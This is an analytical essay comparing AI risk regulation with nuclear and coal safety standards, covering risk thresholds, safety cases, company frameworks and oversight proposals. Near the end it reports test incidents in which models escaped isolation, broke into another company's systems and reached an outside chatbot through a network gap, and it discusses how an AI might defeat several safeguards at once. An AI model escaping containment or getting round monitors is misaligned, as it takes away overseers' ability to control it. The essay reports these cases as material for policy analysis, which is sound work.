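The Washington Examiner article offers a different explanation for public concern. It describes a network of about 200,000 fake Chinese accounts on the social media platform X, with 200 of them assigned to slowing American AI. That is one in a thousand, which seems too few to explain much of the opposition. A fake account can also repeat a true claim, so finding the accounts does not show whether AI is dangerous.

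Supporters of the comparison have a better reply, which is that anti-nuclear activists also felt sure their fear was different and well founded, so people who fear AI should not put much trust in their own certainty. This is a reason to recheck the evidence, but it cannot replace the evidence. People have also been wrongly confident that hazards were harmless, as they were about coal smoke.

### What record does AI have?

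Nuclear reactors have operated for more than 15,000 reactor-years. Even high estimates put the deaths from their worst accidents at around 50,000 or 60,000, a disaster that most of the world would survive.

AI has no accepted worst-case estimate of this kind. Risk assessments for reactors start from a list of parts that can fail, and nobody has an equivalent list for a system that might find ways to do harm its developers never considered. Figures such as Alexander's 20% are personal judgements, and sensible people give very different ones.

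The lack of a catastrophe so far tells us little. About four years have passed since ChatGPT's release. If AI had a 53% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there would still be a 5% chance of getting through four years without one, so by the usual statistical standard the record can't rule out even that absurdly high risk. By the same standard, 15,000 reactor-years without a large release would have ruled out any rate above about 1 in 5,000. (In fact there were two such releases.)

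A past safety record is also a weaker guide for AI than for nuclear power. Heninger notes that countries are still building reactors to designs developed before 1970, so decades of experience apply to new plants. An AI company may replace its best model within months, and the new model may be able to do things the old one could not, so a good record for the old model does not show that the new one is safe.

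Researchers compared the estimated harm from nuclear power with the strictness of its rules and found the rules excessive. Nobody can yet make that comparison for AI, but this doesn't mean that AI is more dangerous than a reactor.

### Everyday harms and possible catastrophes

AI's everyday harms, such as wrong answers, fraud and emotional distress, are much easier to study. Many millions of people use AI, so researchers can count how often something goes wrong and compare it with what those people would otherwise have done. The nuclear case is useful here because regulators spent great effort on radiation doses too small to have any measurable effect, while the alternative to a reactor was often a coal plant that did far more harm.

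A government could make the same mistake by banning chatbots from answering medical questions because they are sometimes wrong. It should first find out how often doctors make similar errors, and how many people would get no advice at all without a chatbot. Aaronson's proposal to wait for evidence of real harm makes sense for problems like these. He also warned that if experts call every rude or mistaken chatbot dangerous, the public will stop listening before a more serious problem arises.

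When a catastrophe is possible, waiting for evidence of harm could mean acting too late. American regulators required containment buildings for reactors without needing a meltdown to show why. The nuclear case supports this kind of precaution because the benefits of rules that limit large accidents are the easiest to defend.

Andreessen's idea of regulating uses also suits everyday harms better than catastrophic ones. A reactor's fuel can melt no matter what its electricity is used for, so the safety rules apply to the reactor itself. If an AI model could carry out a cyberattack while its developer was still testing it, rules about what customers may do with it would come too late.

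AI Impacts argues that the risks of most technologies grow with the amount people build. Two nuclear plants, for example, create about twice as much waste as one. But a single powerful AI system might put the whole world at risk. The nuclear industry has had several serious accidents, and that counts as a good safety record because each did limited damage. The same number of AI failures would be unacceptable if any one could kill everybody.

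The size of the loss also affects when further precautions stop being worthwhile. If each life is valued at $6 million, the death of 8 billion people is a loss of $48 quadrillion, about 100,000 times the loss from the very bad reactor accident considered earlier. Some precautions that would waste money at a reactor could therefore be worth it for AI. But supporters of any particular rule still have to explain how the catastrophe could happen and why the rule would make it less likely.

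### How people use the comparison

Some people who know the nuclear history think the comparison has become a careless slogan. In a 2026 online forum exchange, one participant complained that podcasts on AI policy often claim that regulation killed nuclear power, so it must not kill AI. Another replied that over-regulation did play a huge part in making nuclear power uncompetitive, even if the slogan simplifies the story.

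The first participant accepted much of this, but tried to imagine the same thing happening to AI. In that scenario, officials would keep changing the rules and stop companies halfway through training their models, and AI would never become good or cheap enough to compete with human workers. Removing the rules later would not help, because the experts would have left and nobody would remember how to build a large language model at a reasonable cost. The participant thought slow vaccine development was a better example of regulation holding back progress, since nuclear power depends unusually heavily on an industry's accumulated experience.

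Rules that change without warning would be expensive for AI companies, but they would probably do less lasting damage than they do in nuclear power. A power company that stops work on a reactor is left with a half-finished building that produces no electricity. An AI company that has to stop training a model still has its computers, its earlier models and a saved copy of its work, so it can resume much more easily.

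Academics mostly use nuclear history for other purposes. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons, nuclear power or their regulation, and sorts them into four subjects: the early control of a new technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Many of the works concern bombs rather than power plants. Some, for example, suggest controlling advanced chips as governments control uranium, or setting up an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

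The works on domestic safety tend to treat nuclear regulation as a model to adapt. They recommend that developers show their systems are safe before going ahead, that an outside agency with technical expertise check them, and that companies report accidents and near misses. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, also thinks AI companies can learn a lot from the nuclear industry.

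This does not prove that the researchers considered and rejected the over-regulation argument. Hatz searched for terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation", and left out works that made no recommendations for governing AI or reducing its risks. So her sample was unlikely to include a study of why reactors became expensive, or a blog post against regulating AI.

Hatz also defends the comparison against people who dismiss it because AI is so different. Although AI is software, has many uses, changes quickly and comes mainly from private companies, she argues that a comparison can still supply useful concepts, warn about what failed and encourage people to consider more ambitious policies. She is right that two technologies don't have to be alike in every way for one to offer a warning about the other. But the warning applies only if the cause of the earlier failure is also present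 in the new case, and arguments from nuclear power to AI usually don't show that it is.

American regulators contributed to nuclear power's failure by changing their requirements while companies were building reactors, which forced expensive redesigns. AI regulators could easily do the same. One of the works in Hatz's review recommends that AI developers decide in advance which incidents they will report. If governments also settled their safety requirements before a company began training a model, they could be strict without repeating that mistake.

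## What would follow from judging AI by nuclear's standard, or by coal's?

If governments held AI to the NRC's goal for reactor accidents, AI could have at most a 1 in 2 million chance each year of killing everyone. If they allowed AI the risk that Americans bore from coal smoke in the early 2000s, the limit would be about 1 in 6,700, or 300 times as high. This comparison does not show which standard is right for AI, and nobody can yet calculate AI's risk well enough to tell whether it meets either one.

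### Two ways to close a gap

Suppose a town has two identical streets, with a speed limit of 20 miles an hour on one and 60 on the other. At least one limit must be wrong, but the mismatch doesn't show which. The town could raise the low limit, lower the high one or do some of both. To choose, it would need to know how many people die at each speed and how much time drivers save.

Coal plants have killed far more people than reactors, which could mean that the NRC should relax its rules or that officials should have been much stricter with coal. Scrubbers on American coal plants have already narrowed the gap in deaths without any loosening of reactor rules. People who cite the gap as a reason for light AI rules are assuming that coal's treatment was about right, and they need separate evidence for that. So do people who want AI regulated like a reactor, who are assuming the same about nuclear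 power.

### Working out the limits

The NRC's objective for sudden deaths is 0.1% of the ordinary risk of dying in an accident, which comes to 5 in 10 million, or 1 in 2 million, a year. A person's risk of dying in an accident at a plant is usually lower than the chance that the accident happens, because most accidents kill only some of the people nearby. If a plant had an accident once in 100,000 years and it killed a tenth of the neighbours, each neighbour's risk would be 1 in a million a year. But if an AI catastrophe killed everyone, each person's risk would equal the chance of the catastrophe. Under the NRC's objective, that chance could therefore be at most 1 in 2 million a year.

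For coal, Henneman and colleagues estimated more than 43,000 deaths a year between 1999 and 2007, when the United States had about 290 million people:

43,000 / 290 million = 0.00015, or about 1 in 6,700 a year

British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death from a plant unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). The table includes both figures as limits on the yearly chance that AI kills all 8 billion people.

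| Basis for the limit | Highest chance per year | Chance over a century | Average deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC objective for sudden death | 1 in 2 million | 0.005% | 4,000 |
| British "broadly acceptable" level | 1 in 1 million | 0.01% | 8,000 |
| US coal deaths, 2020 | 1 in 200,000 | 0.05% | 40,000 |
| British "unacceptable" level | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 800,000 |
| US coal deaths, early 2000s | 1 in 6,700 | 1.5% | 1.2 million |

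The early coal figure is higher than the level British regulators consider unacceptable. It reflects what happened under rules that set no limit on deaths. No official ever decided that 43,000 deaths a year were acceptable, so the figure isn't really a standard. Once researchers could measure the harm, few people argued that the electricity justified it.

A regulator would have to divide the NRC figure among AI companies before applying it to any one of them. The NRC applies its objective to the neighbours of one plant, but a catastrophe caused by any AI developer could reach everyone on Earth. If five companies each used the full allowance, a person's total risk would be five times the objective, so keeping the total at 1 in 2 million would require holding each company to 1 in 10 million. The coal figure would also have to be divided among the companies, because it is a total for all American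 coal plants.

For many people, the choice between these limits would make no difference. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in 2023 that the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe from AI was about 10% to 25%, according to *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024). Such a catastrophe need not kill everyone. But if someone believes there is a 10% chance of extinction, spread evenly over 20 years, their estimate is about 0.5% a year. That is roughly 35 times the coal figure and 10,000 times the NRC figure, so AI would fail both standards. Someone who puts the risk at 1 in 10 million a year would think AI passes both. The choice of standard matters only to people whose estimates fall in between, so most of the argument about how strict to be is about how likely the catastrophe is.

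### What a limit on individual risk leaves out

If separate accidents killed about 4,000 of the world's 8 billion people every year, each person's annual risk of death would be 1 in 2 million. Each person would face the same risk if the only danger were instead a 1 in 2 million chance each year of a catastrophe that killed everyone. A limit on individual risk therefore treats the two situations alike, even though only the catastrophe would leave nobody alive to carry on.

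Extinction would also prevent the births of everyone who would have lived later. If humanity would otherwise last another 10,000 years, with 100 million births a year, that is a trillion people, or 125 times as many as are alive today. Counting each of them as a death would make the NRC figure about 125 times stricter, at 1 in 250 million a year, and the coal figure about 1 in 840,000. Whether to count them therefore matters nearly as much as the choice between the nuclear and coal standards. Philosophers disagree about this, since a person who is never born isn't there to suffer a loss, and nobody knows how long humanity would last.

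A regulator could try to weigh the whole loss instead of each person's share. Engineers usually multiply the probability of an accident by its severity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how AI developers should argue that their systems are safe, points out that this calculation fails if a system has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, because the severity seems infinite. It suggests using the British rule that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which is similar to ALARA. Under ALARP, a company keeps adding precautions until the next one would cost far too much for the safety it brings.

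That doesn't solve the problem by itself, because a company facing an infinite loss would have to keep spending on safety forever or stop operating. Someone must first put a finite value on the loss, which the rule seemed to avoid. ALARP could also come to require every available precaution, as the NRC thinks ALARA did.

### Proposals that borrowed from nuclear safety

Several experts proposed nuclear-style rules for AI in 2023 and 2024. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called for governments to license powerful AI systems and require developers to show that a system was safe before releasing it. The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf argued in 2023 for applying nuclear-style regulation to the harms AI was already causing. She later co-wrote the AI Now Institute's report against loosening radiation rules.

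Khlaaf's idea avoids much of the difficulty with numbers because it deals with harms that investigators can count, unlike a catastrophe that has never happened. For example, they can count how often a program that screens job applicants discriminates against some of them, so a regulator could set a limit and check whether the program meets it.

*Taking control* (2023) applied the same burden of proof to catastrophes. It proposed banning AI development above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer had positive evidence of safety. It conceded that AI experts did not know how to provide such evidence, so in practice the proposal would have banned all development above that threshold until someone found a way.

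In 2024, Wasil and colleagues developed the idea into a more detailed scheme called affirmative safety. A regulator would set a maximum probability for each kind of disaster it was worried about, and developers would have to show that they stayed below it. The paper's illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for a widespread loss of control over AI and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock that society has not prepared for. Developers could use technical evidence from how the model behaves in tests, what researchers can learn about its internal workings, and how the company trained it. They would also have to show good security, a sound safety culture and plans for emergencies.

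The suggested limits have no time period, so they are hard to compare with the NRC's. If the loss-of-control limit of 1 in 100,000 applies to each year, it is 20 times looser than the NRC figure and 15 times stricter than the early coal figure. If it applies to a whole century, it works out to 1 in 10 million a year, five times stricter than the NRC figure. A regulator would have to set the period before a developer could know whether it had complied.

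The NRC's rule could easily be misapplied to AI. The paper's main text says that plants must keep the risk of death from reactor accidents below 0.1%, and a footnote explains that this means 0.1% of other risks Americans face. A reader who missed the footnote might allow AI a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year, which is 2,000 times the NRC figure and nearly seven times the early coal figure.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, were more cautious about using probabilities. In the simplest version of a risk threshold, a company estimates the risk, compares it with a limit set in advance and chooses any precautions that bring it below that limit. Koessler and colleagues thought estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to decide much on their own, so they recommended using a risk threshold mainly to set capability thresholds, the levels of ability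 at which a company must add precautions.

For example, a regulator might decide that AI may add no more than a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a deadly engineered epidemic. Experts would estimate how skilled an AI model would have to be to raise the risk to that limit. Developers would then test new models for that level of skill, which is much easier than estimating the chance of an epidemic for each one. The experts' estimate could still be badly wrong, but outsiders could see the reasoning and challenge it.

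### Why nobody can calculate AI's risk like a reactor's

Confirming with 95% confidence that a risk is no higher than 1 in 2 million a year, by observation alone, would take about 6 million years without a catastrophe. Reactor engineers instead use probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the failure rates of separate safeguards. If three safeguards each fail 1 time in 100 when needed, and their failures are unrelated, all three fail together 1 time in a million.

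The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains why AI developers can't yet do the same. The forum is an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the paper, aviation regulators can limit crashes per flight hour because they have plenty of data and understand how aircraft fail, but AI has no such history, may fail in new ways, and affects society through interactions that are hard to model. The forum expects risk thresholds to be a more direct basis for decisions if reliable ways to estimate risk become available.

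AI companies have an interest in avoiding a numerical limit, but researchers who want better risk assessment agree that setting one is difficult. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the nuclear method assumes engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail. That is hard to do for a large language model, which learns from huge amounts of text, works in open-ended settings, makes decisions by a process nobody fully understands and can fail in ways that hide the error.

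A single capability might also let an AI system defeat several safeguards. Suppose that containment, monitoring and an emergency stop each fail 1 time in 100, but that a model capable of escaping containment has an even chance of getting past each of the others. All three then fail together 1 time in 400, rather than the 1 in a million expected if the failures were independent. Reactors can also lose several safeguards to one cause, as the tsunami at Fukushima showed, but an AI system might actively search for weaknesses in its safeguards.

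Researchers are working on two partial solutions. One is to write out detailed scenarios, such as the steps of a cyberattack, and estimate how likely and how harmful each would be. The other is to use a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. Analysts update the probabilities as developers run tests or incidents occur. Both methods depend heavily on experts' guesses where there is no data, and Jackson and colleagues found no agreement on best practice. This leaves a legal gap, because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it.

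Both sides accept that nobody can yet calculate the probability of a serious AI accident. That is a strong objection to writing a limit of 1 in 2 million into law now, because a company could produce almost any number by choosing convenient assumptions. It is a weaker objection to strict rules in general, since American officials regulated reactors strictly for about two decades before they had a full calculation of the risk. The two sides disagree about what a company should be allowed to do until the probability can be calculated, and their answers depend on how harmful they think a delay would be.

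### What developers use instead

Capability thresholds had become the most common kind of threshold by 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, has two main levels. The company promises not to release a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. If a model reaches "Critical" capability, safeguards must also be in place during development.

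A capability threshold sets the point at which the company should act, but not how much risk may remain afterwards. One executive could take "sufficiently minimised" to mean a risk of 1 in 2 million, and another a risk of 1 in 1,000. So nobody can say whether the framework is closer to the nuclear standard or the coal standard.

Many developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds over some baseline. This resembles the argument that a reactor is safe enough because it replaces a coal plant. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* objects that companies choose different baselines, so their results are hard to compare. A moving baseline is worse because it can hide a large total increase. If each new model is 10% riskier than the last and the company compares it only with that one, each increase looks small, but after ten models the risk is 2.6 times as high.

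After an unreleased model reached outside systems during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules (eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026)). The following month it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Other industries where accidents can kill people already use them. OpenAI thinks companies should have to produce safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

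The guidelines include some real checks. According to a Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague must look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissent, which the training team must answer. Each senior leader who reviews the case has a veto. If nobody responds to an urgent safety alert in time, training stops automatically.

In November 2026, OpenAI described its wider system in *Managing frontier AI risk*. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, explains how it works. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. During research, the company relies mainly on isolating models from the internet and monitoring them, because it doesn't yet trust training alone to make them behave. Once staff or customers use a model, training and automatic filters matter more. A central control system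 can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

This looks a lot like early reactor regulation, with several layers of protection but no calculation of the overall probability of an accident. It has also begun to produce the kind of data that such a calculation would need. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped their isolation during a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 September another model found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work.

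OpenAI's containment failed twice in under three months, so nobody should have treated it as a safeguard that fails once in a century. The chance of a catastrophe can't be calculated from those failures, and OpenAI has since strengthened its containment, so the old failure rate may no longer apply. If companies had to report every such failure, analysts could estimate how often the early steps towards a disaster occur, as nuclear researchers do with near misses, but they would still have to guess at the later steps.

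### Who checks the safety case?

When a company wants to build a reactor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides whether the company's evidence is good enough. OpenAI's executives review their own company's safety cases, with oversight from a board committee. Even honest reviewers may find it hard to delay a product their company has spent billions of dollars on, so their power to veto a release is a weaker safeguard than a regulator's licence.

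Calls for outside control have continued. In October 2026 a former safety lead at OpenAI said AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" before a release (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). OpenAI has also asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules based on capabilities and supported California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors.

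An American policy proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), borrows more directly from nuclear oversight. It criticizes the current practice of letting companies decide for themselves which models are dangerous. Federal agencies would instead have six months to set hazard levels for AI, much as the Department of Energy classifies nuclear facilities by hazard. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each level would require its own safeguards, and independent examiners would work inside the companies, as the NRC's inspectors do at reactors. A regulator could start this system without knowing the probability of a catastrophe, but it would still have to decide how much protection each level needs.
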